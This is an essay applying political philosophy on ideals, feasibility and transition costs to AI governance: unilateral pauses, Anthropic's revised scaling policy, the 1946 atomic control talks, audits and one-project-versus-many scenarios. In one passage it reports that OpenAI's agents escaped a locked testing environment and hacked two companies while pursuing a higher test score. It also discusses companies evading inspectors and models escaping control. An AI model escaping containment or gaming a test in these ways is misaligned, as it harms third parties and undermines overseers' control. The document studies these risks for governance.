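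Like Popper's piecemeal reform, Barrett's strategy depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, a 60 per cent chance of failing in a way people can reverse, and a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently, for example by causing human extinction. People who keep trying have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding before a permanent failure, because 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If every failure were reversible, they would almost certainly succeed eventually.

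People can reduce this danger by experimenting on a small scale. A city can try an AI system in one office and switch it off if it makes too many mistakes. But a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can't recall every copy. A small trial also doesn't always show what would happen in a large one, since an AI system that is safe in one office might not be safe in charge of an army. People making decisions like these have to judge the result in advance, using the kind of forecast that Barrett and Gaus consider least reliable.

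## How non-compliance, sequence and permissible means limit a target's use

A government that can't undo a step has to judge the steps toward a target as well as the target itself. Simmons, who thinks reformers should identify the just society first, takes three tests from Rawls for any policy meant to bring it about. The policy has to be politically possible, likely to succeed and morally permissible. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, lists a fourth standard from the same discussion, that reformers should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones.

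Simmons applies the tests to whole strategies. As Hendrix explains, a policy that makes a society worse for a time can pass if the alternatives would permanently prevent full justice. Simmons thinks that moral philosophers can judge whether a policy is permissible, but that judging whether it is possible and effective takes political scientists, economists and psychologists who know the society in question. So even Simmons, who firmly believes in targets, thinks that choosing a policy requires a lot of information that the target doesn't contain.

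### Whether a reform is politically possible

People call a reform politically impossible both when it would break the laws of physics and when the present legislature would vote against it. The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith separate these cases in *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012). Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule a reform out. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, make it less likely to succeed, and people can sometimes change them. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also think a claim about feasibility should specify who would act, what they would do, what would result and in what circumstances. The claim "A worldwide pause in AI training is feasible", for example, omits who would bring the pause about.

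If no hard constraint rules a reform out, its feasibility is the probability that the people concerned would succeed if they tried. This can be very different from the probability that the reform will happen. For example, a legislature might have a 60 per cent chance of creating a competent AI inspectorate if it tried, but only a 5 per cent chance of trying. The inspectorate is then fairly feasible, although the chance that it will be created is only 3 per cent.

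The legislature can't use its own reluctance as an excuse, since it could decide to try. But an AI company deciding whether to rely on future inspectors has to use the 3 per cent figure, because it doesn't control the legislature. Other people's unwillingness is part of the company's circumstances, even when it is wrong.

The definition is harder to apply to groups. If every AI company tried to pause, they would almost certainly succeed, so a pause seems highly feasible for the companies as a group. But that doesn't help any single company, because it can't make the others try.

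Soft constraints can also change, and Gilabert argues elsewhere that people may have "dynamic" duties to make more things feasible later. A government that can't detect a secret training run this year might have a duty to fund research on how to do so. Distant targets therefore have some practical use, because people may not think of removing an obstacle unless they want something it blocks.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, is less optimistic about such targets. He extends the economist's production possibility frontier, which shows the combinations of goods an economy could produce with its resources, to the social arrangements people could bring about. He uses it to argue that people can't reasonably expect pursuing a long-term ideal to lead them to the best feasible arrangement. For instance, a country might assign its few technical experts to prepare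 for an ideal treaty, then have too few left to run the weaker one its rivals would sign.

What people can achieve also depends on why others resist. Hendrix sketches three explanations:

- One, associated with John Stuart Mill, is that people hold on to inherited ideas without examining them. Better arguments and evidence should then gradually remove the resistance.
- Another comes from Karl Marx, who traced such ideas to the way a society organises production. If that is right, evidence about AI risk will achieve little while companies and investors make money from speed.
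- On Michel Foucault's account, institutions and accepted knowledge support each other. Experts trained and employed by AI companies might then share the companies' assumptions without noticing, and reformers would have reason to distrust their own judgement too.

Hendrix accepts that a theory of the ideal may come first logically, but suggests that people may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to fight.

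### Losses midway

A reform that is feasible at the start can lose support before it is complete. The political scientist Adam Przeworski described this problem in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985). He supposed, for the sake of argument, that workers would be better off under socialism than under capitalism. They might still lose income during the transition, because owners would stop investing once they expected to lose their property. Workers who knew this could reasonably vote against socialism even if they agreed it was the better system. Przeworski called this period of loss the valley of the transition.

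In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright asked whether a government that broke sharply with capitalism could survive a "transition trough", a period in which most people's material conditions worsen, while holding free elections. He thought survival depended on the trough's depth and length, and he doubted that the government could keep enough voters.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reform costs a society 20 units a year for nine years and then brings a gain of 30 a year. Over 20 years, the society gains 150 overall. But it holds elections after the fourth and eighth years, and at each one the reform's opponents have a 40 per cent chance of winning and repealing it. The reform then has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving. Repeal at the first election would leave the society with a loss of 80, and repeal at the second with a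 loss of 160. The expected result over 20 years is therefore

0.36 × 150 − 0.40 × 80 − 0.24 × 160 ≈ −16

The reform would be worth having if everyone kept to it, but it is worse than nothing given how people will probably vote. A smaller reform with a shorter trough might be better, even if it led to a less attractive society. The result also depends on the period we consider. Over 30 years, the expected gain is about 92.

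A long pause in AI development could have a trough of this kind. People would give up medicines and income from the first year, but they would not see the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, if the pause worked. Supporters might therefore need to keep the pause short, compensate people who lose from it, or find a benefit that voters would notice before the next election.

### When only one developer pauses

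The test of likely success depends heavily on what others do. Suppose two AI companies, Careful and Rival, are close to building a dangerous system, and Rival will not pause unless Careful does. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both pause and 10 per cent if neither does. If only Careful pauses, the chance is 30 per cent, because Rival takes fewer precautions and would then be in the lead.

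Let q be the probability that Rival follows if Careful pauses. The chance of catastrophe after Careful pauses is then

2q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 28q per cent

If Careful pauses, the risk is below 10 per cent only if q, the probability that Rival follows, is more than 20/28, or about 71 per cent. If Careful thinks Rival is as likely to follow as not, pausing would raise the risk from 10 to 16 per cent.

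Both companies may want the same future. Suppose each believes it is the careful one, accepts these figures, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other would follow. Neither will pause, so both will face a 10 per cent risk although they would prefer the 2 per cent they could have had. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each side would do its part if it were confident that the other would too. A better description of the future they both want wouldn't give them that confidence.

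A company that also wants to win might continue even if it were sure that its competitor would pause. Rival would do so only if it valued being alone in front more than avoiding 28 percentage points of risk. In that case, even perfect information about Careful's plans wouldn't make Rival pause, and somebody would have to change its incentives.

The 71 per cent figure depends on how dangerous a lone pause is assumed to be. If the chance of catastrophe after a lone pause were c per cent, the threshold for q would be (c − 10)/(c − 2). If c is 12, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and if c is below 10, Careful should pause whatever Rival does. People who argue about unilateral pauses are often disagreeing about c, and they could make progress by asking how far ahead Careful is, how long it would pause, and how much Rival relies on copying it. A company with a year's lead could probably pause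 for six weeks without being overtaken.

Additional rivals make the condition harder to meet. If each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of following, and a single rival that doesn't follow raises the risk to 30 per cent, Careful can pause with three rivals, because the chance that all of them follow is about 73 per cent. With four rivals, that chance falls to about 66 per cent, which is too low.

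Careful could instead promise to pause as soon as Rival does. The risk would then never rise above 10 per cent, provided Careful could tell whether Rival had really stopped. But if Rival makes the same promise, each may wait for the other indefinitely. They need a way to stop at the same moment and to check that the other has stopped.

The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose Rival says it has paused, and Careful thinks there is an even chance that it has. An inspector always clears a company that has paused and catches a proportion d of those that have not. If Rival passes, the probability that it has paused is 1/(2 − d), which exceeds the 71 per cent threshold when d is more than 60 per cent. An inspector could therefore miss more than a third of the companies that have not paused and still be good enough, though a company that knew how the inspector worked might evade detection more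 easily.

This is also an unusual case of partial compliance. Valentini imagines Hugh, who campaigns for reform for five hours a week, which is his fair share. Others do nothing, but Hugh may owe no more than his five hours because extra hours would make little difference. She suggests that people should do whatever is reasonably within their power to respond to injustice. In her examples, doing one's share when others don't is useful or, at worst, pointless and unpleasant. If Careful does its share when others don't, it could put everyone in greater danger. What is reasonable for Careful to do therefore depends on q and c, and it can't determine its duty from what a fair agreement would require of each company.

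### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic used a similar argument when it rewrote its main safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

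Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It says the previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other leading developers did. The new version drops that commitment on the grounds that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

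Anthropic now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. For models that could greatly help skilled teams make new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. For the industry, it recommends the more demanding step of making a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

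The industry list is a target outcome in a modest sense, and Anthropic calls it the "north star" for its planning and public policy work. It is also a benchmark, because the company must publish regular risk reports that, according to Anthropic's (2026) post about the rewrite, will address any gaps between its own protections and the recommendations. So Anthropic has kept demanding recommendations for a safe industry while making its own obligations depend on what other companies do. Someone who knew only the recommendations couldn't have predicted whether the company would promise to pause.

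An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay its work:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
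| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first situation, c is low because a company well ahead can stop without losing its lead. In the second, Anthropic's rivals are already doing their part, so q is close to 1. Anthropic does not commit to delay when its competitors are level with it and careless, which is when pausing alone might do harm.

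The policy also makes no clear commitment for when the company doesn't know which situation it is in. Anthropic expects this to happen often and says it will have to use its judgement. In the two-company example, a developer that wanted only to reduce the risk would pause once it was 75 per cent confident that its rival would follow, but few people would call that strong evidence. The policy may therefore require fewer delays than its own reasoning supports. However, in its notes on version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

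Besides concern about pausing alone, Anthropic had another reason for the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold. On biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't conclude from these results that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available before it finished.

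American politics had meanwhile turned against regulation, and no single company could provide some of the protections that future models might need. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future requirements to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

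Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* read the original commitment as unconditional and called the change "massive". The commenter argued that the company could have made the commitment conditional on what others did if that was what it meant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with Time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

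The commenter is right about the size of the change, which also has a drawback that Anthropic's argument leaves out. A firm promise to pause can make rivals more willing to pause too, because they no longer fear stopping alone. If every company adopted Anthropic's new terms, the leading ones might all continue while waiting for strong evidence about one another. Withdrawing a promise before it becomes hard to keep also gives rivals less reason to believe the company's next one. Yet if c is 30 per cent and q is low, keeping the promise would make a catastrophe more likely, and few people would want a company to do that to protect its reputation. Anthropic doesn't estimate either number, so outsiders can't easily check whether its reason is good enough.

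Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. That would remove much of the uncertainty about what rivals are doing. But companies and countries would have to accept outside control before they knew whether everyone else would. Governments faced the same difficulty with the atomic bomb.

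### Who gives up what first

In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, which both the Soviet Union and the United States supported. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and to set up effective safeguards, including inspection. It also said the work should proceed in stages, with success at each stage building the confidence needed for the next.

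The American government already had a committee, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, working on a plan. A group of advisers chaired by David Lilienthal, and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department published in March. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police a world in which each country ran its own nuclear industry, because the same uranium and plants could serve a power station or a bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, run all the dangerous plants and license countries to do safer work.

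The authority's plants would be spread among different countries. If a government seized those on its territory, others would know at once and have time to respond before it could build a bomb. The report relied on this warning more than on punishment. It required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage after the authority began work, though not immediately, and left the timing to political leaders.

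President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working.

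Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. The commission would work separately on measures to enforce the ban. He also refused to weaken the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where it was usually outvoted.

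On 30 December, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But no plan could work without Soviet participation, and the talks made little further progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Both plans ended with no country owning atomic bombs and some international system to keep it that way, but each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk in getting there. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and to trust the Americans to give them up afterwards. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its only advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bombs.

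In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the system of control take effect at the same time. Western governments objected that countries could begin to obey a ban in a day, whereas a system of control might take years to become effective. Even if the two treaties had started on the same date, the United States would have had to disarm before the inspectors were ready.

Dividing an agreement into small steps can reduce the risk of going first. Suppose a country gains 30 if both sides disarm, but loses 50 if it disarms first and the other doesn't follow. It should go first only if it thinks the chance that the other will follow is above 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If it could disarm in ten equal steps, the first would put only 5 at risk. The chance would then need to be just over 14 per cent, assuming that a country which matched the first step would also match the rest. That assumption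 could be wrong, because a country might match nine steps in order to cheat on the tenth. Some steps also can't be divided or reversed, such as showing foreign inspectors where secret factories are.

Baruch's plan also failed for reasons other than the order of its steps. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, well before Baruch spoke. The US Navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after his speech, while the commission was meeting. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the demand for punishment added nothing useful to a treaty and was very likely to prevent Soviet agreement. Either government may have preferred having its own bombs to any arrangement it could realistically get. If so, their commitment to the shared goal was weaker than their speeches suggested, and a better sequence might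 only have revealed this sooner.

Action might have had a better chance earlier, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb to give up. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr tried to bring the two governments together to avoid an arms race. According to Convergence Analysis, he interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but Roosevelt deferred to Winston Churchill, whose meeting with Bohr went badly.

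Governments that wanted to limit AI would face some of the same choices. Stopping a training run is easier to reverse than destroying a bomb, so a country could go first at less risk and resume if others cheated. But AI models are easier to hide than uranium plants and, unlike bombs, can be copied in moments. An agreement to delete a dangerous model might therefore need inspectors in place before anyone deleted anything, and companies would resist showing inspectors their methods until they knew their rivals would do the same.

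### What a valuable target may permit

Some people expect an ideal to show them which methods they may use to reach it, a role Barrett calls a gauge. The simplest version of this idea is that the means should resemble the end. That seems right for a democratic movement that runs itself democratically, but as a general rule it forbids too much. If the ideal society is peaceful, the rule would forbid taking up arms against a violent dictator. It would also stop a company today from keeping its most dangerous models secret from thieves if developers in an ideal world would share all their research.

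Defenders of the gauge role usually reply that reformers should respect the values behind the ideal, even if they can't yet follow its rules. This is more plausible, but it means that the values determine what is permissible, and people can apply them directly. Someone who cares about safety and openness can decide when secrecy is justified without first describing a world where it is no longer needed.

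Rawls thought that people in a nearly just society may protest by breaking the law without violence, while more militant resistance may be justified in a much less just one. If the distance from the ideal measures how serious an injustice is, people need the ideal to know how forcefully they may resist.

Barrett tests this by changing first what people know about their society and then their ideal. If people discover that their society practises slavery, violence might be justified to free the slaves. Suppose they instead adopt a more demanding ideal, on which even differences in natural talent should not affect how well people's lives go. This could put their society as much farther from the ideal as the discovery of slavery did, but it would be strange to conclude that they may now use violence they had ruled out the day before. Barrett infers that people judge the severity of an injustice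 by the injustice itself rather than by the society's distance from an ideal. This also counts against Simmons's view that, without an ideal, nobody can say which injustices are graver.

This point matters especially for AI because people can raise their ideal so far. Someone who comes to believe that the best future contains trillions of happy lives will see a much larger gap between that future and the present, even though nobody has behaved any worse. If the size of the gap determined what she was permitted to do, changing her mind about population ethics might entitle her to sabotage a laboratory she had been obliged to leave alone.

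Bertrand Russell's proposal of August 1945 shows how such reasoning can lead to war. He wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly on atomic bombs to make other countries disarm. In the essay *The Bomb and Civilization*, which Convergence Analysis quotes at length, he argued that "either war or civilization must end". The international authority he wanted would need its own armed forces and control of all the world's uranium. He was willing to exempt close allies that shared their military secrets. After any short wars that proved necessary, he thought a new League of Nations could keep the peace under American leadership.

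Russell's plan arguably passes the test of political possibility, since for a few years only the United States had the bomb, but its chances of success were doubtful. Einstein pointed out that no military leader believed the United States could make Russia surrender without a costly invasion of Europe and Asia. He expected that the victors would then have to spend generations rebuilding Western Europe and policing the Soviet Union.

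The plan would face a moral objection even if Russell had been right about the fighting, because it involved attacking a country to prevent it from making a weapon that the attacker already had. Many people think a war needs a better justification than the good it would do afterwards. It should at least be necessary, and in August 1945 nobody had yet offered the Soviet Union an agreement to reject. Baruch presented his plan ten months later.

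A sufficiently valuable target seems to outweigh any such objection. Suppose a war would kill 10 million people and raise the chance of a lasting good future by one in 100,000. If that future contained a trillion lives that would otherwise never exist, and each counted as much as a life today, the war would add 10 million lives in expectation, as many as it killed. With two trillion, the war would seem clearly worthwhile. Anyone who reasons only in this way can justify any atrocity by describing a large enough future.

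One reply is that nobody can measure such a small effect. A forecaster who says that a war would raise the chance of a good future by one in 100,000 can't know that it wouldn't lower the chance by as much, while the deaths are nearly certain. This is a good reason to reject the most extreme arguments, but not Russell's. He thought the war would very probably bring lasting peace and that the alternative was the end of civilisation.

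Moral limits must therefore constrain policy to some degree even when we are confident in the forecast. Some philosophers think these limits are absolute. Others think they give way when enough is at stake, but this doesn't solve the problem, because supporters of a target can always claim that the stakes are high enough. Simmons's third test, moral permissibility, doesn't settle the matter either. Hendrix observes that neither Simmons nor Rawls defines permissibility very precisely, and interprets it as a requirement not to infringe anyone's legitimate interests too profoundly.

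There is also a practical reason to keep the limits firm. Any government with a vision of the future and a temporary advantage could have used Russell's argument. If it justified American leaders in starting a war to secure their idea of lasting peace, it also justified Soviet leaders in starting one for communism once they had the means. Each side would then have to fear an attack from anyone sure enough of their goal, and would have more reason to strike first. Companies that want AI to turn out well can more easily trust each other if they have all ruled out sabotage and seizing power, however good the future they hope for.

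Wrongful means can also change the result. Russell's international authority would have begun under one leading country that kept its own weapons, and other countries would have depended on its willingness to give up control later. Wright raised a similar worry about the transition trough. A socialist party could get through the difficult years by suspending elections, but he thought a party that did so was very unlikely to build the democratic and equal society it had promised, because people who had learned to rule without consent would still be in charge at the end.

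## Which current AI policies depend on the choice of end state

AI companies that have ruled out sabotage and seizing power still have to decide how fast to train new models and who may inspect them. Governments have to decide whether one project or many should build the most capable AI, and which decisions about it to make permanent. According to Necessity, nobody can make these choices well without first having a target outcome. One test is whether people with very different targets would choose differently.

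Under a lasting limit on superintelligence, people permanently keep AI below some level of capability. In a long reflection, they live safely for a long time while they work out what future they want, and they may or may not build superintelligence afterwards. Under rapid development, companies compete to build more capable AI as soon as they can, and markets largely determine how it is used. A long reflection is meant to be an intermediate state, but it can guide policy in the same way as the other two.

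The comparison is fair only if everyone has the same forecasts. Suppose they agree that superintelligence is possible, that rushing to build it could cause a catastrophe, that delay would reduce this risk, and that countries could enforce an agreement to slow down. Their goals would then seem to imply these answers, although some real supporters would disagree:

| Policy | Lasting limit | Long reflection | Rapid development |
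|---|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier training while the risk is high | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for less time |
| Keep it slow once AI is safe | Yes, permanently | Until people have decided what they want | No |
| Outside evaluators, audits and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One project or many | Nobody builds superintelligence; many may work below the limit | Several partners, none able to act alone | Many competitors |
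| Publish the most capable models | Only below the limit | Not if they could end the reflection | Yes, once defences are ready |
| Values trained into AI | Respect the limit | Accept correction | Whatever customers want, within the law |
| Legal rights for AI | None that would weaken the limit | Only ones that people can later change | Ones that help AI do business |

### Slowing frontier training

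On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for its new capabilities.

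A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

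People with such different plans could sign because, as Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they were asking for mechanisms for future coordination, not for a change of pace now. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, which probably helped, since nobody had to say when they would use the mechanisms or for how long.

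*Pacing the Frontier*'s signers wanted tools for slowing AI development, and some people who want it to stop make a very similar request. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. The team wants countries to use it for a halt that could last decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely. But the team argues that people who doubt AI will escape human control should also want an Off Switch, because it would help against dangers such as terrorism.

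Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He and the MIRI team could still support much of the same work on monitoring computing power and checking whether countries keep their promises. They would disagree about how strong these mechanisms should be, since one that could delay training by six months might not stop it for 30 years. A stronger mechanism would also give more power to whoever controlled it.

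An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people had endorsed it. The letter leaves a similar question open, because people can sign it whether they expect the conditions never to be met or hope to meet them in ten years.

In September, Amodei went further than the July letter and called for companies to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says companies would still train models and make technical progress, but would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

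Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker policy than pacing development, and it would not have prevented the July attacks, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

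The companies' own pauses required even less agreement about the future. A company that can't contain its agents has a reason to stop training them until it can, whatever it hopes superintelligence will do. Anthropic's delay in November was also compatible with many end states, since it gave the company more time to work on security and alignment.

#### How long to wait

People who want different end states are more likely to disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a delay, 7 per cent after a one-year delay, 5 per cent after two years, 4 per cent after three and 3.5 per cent after four. A supporter of rapid development thinks that each year of delay reduces the value of a good future with AI by 1.5 per cent, partly because people die of diseases that AI could have cured. Her best choice is a two-year delay, because a third year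 would reduce the risk by only one percentage point.

A supporter of the long reflection might put the loss from each year of delay at only 0.2 per cent, and would then want to wait at least four years. Someone who wants a lasting limit would not resume development even if the risk fell to zero. But all three would vote for a delay next year.

Two people who both want rapid development might vote differently on a delay. If one of them thought the risk was only 2 per cent now and would fall to 1 per cent after a year, she would oppose even a one-year delay. They could settle their disagreement only by examining the risk.

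The case for a delay can also depend on its purpose, and so on the end state. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research. But supporters of a long reflection could have used the time to build institutions, and supporters of a lasting limit might have found it easier to stop AI before so many companies depended on it.

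Once AI is safe, the three groups have no shared reason to keep development slow. People choosing a policy would then have to decide whether a world with safe superintelligence is better than one without it, and whether it is worth waiting to find out. They would need some idea of how good each world could be, but they might not need to describe the best version of either.

#### Whether America can afford to slow down

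Amodei argues that slowing AI development must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His position is partly about ends, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. It also depends on whether a slowdown would let them do so, which is a question about feasibility.

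Avi Parrack thinks the United States could probably slow down without losing its advantage over China. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, he argues that this advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than from a lead of a few months. As AI automates research, a country with more computing power can do research faster and run more AI workers. Parrack worries most about setbacks happening together, such as a slowdown while chip export controls fail.

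If Parrack is wrong, someone who shares Amodei's goals might oppose a slowdown by American companies alone. But the size of the American lead would matter less to someone who wants a lasting limit on both countries, because the limit would bar either one from using a lead to build superintelligence.

### Outside evaluators, audits and incident reports

People who want to do different things with AI can use the same evidence about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It argues that this would let people adopt AI systems with confidence, without relying on companies to assess themselves.

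Supporters of rapid development have a strong interest in customers trusting AI, because those who don't will be slower to buy it. Supporters of a lasting limit need inspectors to tell them whether anyone is about to cross it. During a long reflection, people would need to know about any project that could end it early. None of these groups has to accept the others' reasons.

Amodei wants evaluators to have the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, and by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

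A government can reject an AI slowdown and still support outside checks, as Donald Trump's administration has done. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto writes that Trump refused to slow AI down and said "whoever wins AI wins". But Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators.

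The Chinese government also seems more willing to exchange information than to slow down. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Yet during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government that intends to win the race could still want to know about the other's accidents.

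The hotline might also help governments that later decide to do more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. It says this would create an option for international cooperation that neither country has to use now.

Some legal requirements already exist without agreement on a final goal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York require developers to publish summaries of their tests, their safety frameworks, and reports on the capabilities and risks of their leading models. Anthropic also wants the law to require regular reports on a company's overall risk, and a review by at least one independent evaluator.

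In November, Amodei proposed that federal legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on speed. People who favor different end states should find the first three easier to accept than the last, because measures like audits produce information, while a speed limit requires somebody to decide how much progress is too much.

The choice of end state can matter again when an evaluator finds a problem. Suppose she reports that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping from the company's control. A supporter of rapid development and a supporter of a lasting limit could have agreed to hire her, but the first might release the model with extra monitoring while the second might want the company to delete it.

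Some people will reject outside checks for other reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wants technology and markets to develop with little regulation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds that his manifesto portrays regulators and sceptics as obstacles to progress. If he opposes audits because he thinks they slow companies down without preventing accidents, evidence could change his mind. But if he thinks officials have no right to inspect private companies, he has a moral objection to the audits themselves that would apply whatever end state they served.

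### One project or many

MIRI's team compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI and eventually use them. Under a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with limited regulation, much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

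The team rates how likely each scenario is to cause four kinds of catastrophe:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Off Switch and Halt is rated at least as safe as every other scenario in every column. Someone who accepted the ratings and cared only about these risks could therefore choose it without deciding how to weigh war against misuse or which end state to aim for. The team leaves open how humanity should develop AI after a halt, and lists "not a complete strategy" among the scenario's drawbacks.

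A halt would also be difficult to put into practice and would delay the benefits of AI. If someone who wants rapid development adds a column for speed, Off Switch and Halt no longer matches or beats the others in every column. The choice then depends on how much risk she would accept for earlier benefits.

The national project has the most definite end point. If everything went well, the United States could suppress rival projects and perhaps force other countries to accept an international order it leads. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control might lower the rating for loss of control but still object to one country having that much power. The team considers the project extremely dangerous and does not endorse it.

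A lasting limit would require someone to enforce it, but not a project to build superintelligence. Many companies could develop AI below the limit, provided there were few enough powerful data centres for inspectors to watch. A supporter of the long reflection would worry that a single project could end it alone, and might prefer several partners who can block one another. Rapid development under competition is meant to let companies and their customers choose between rival approaches, which a single project would prevent.

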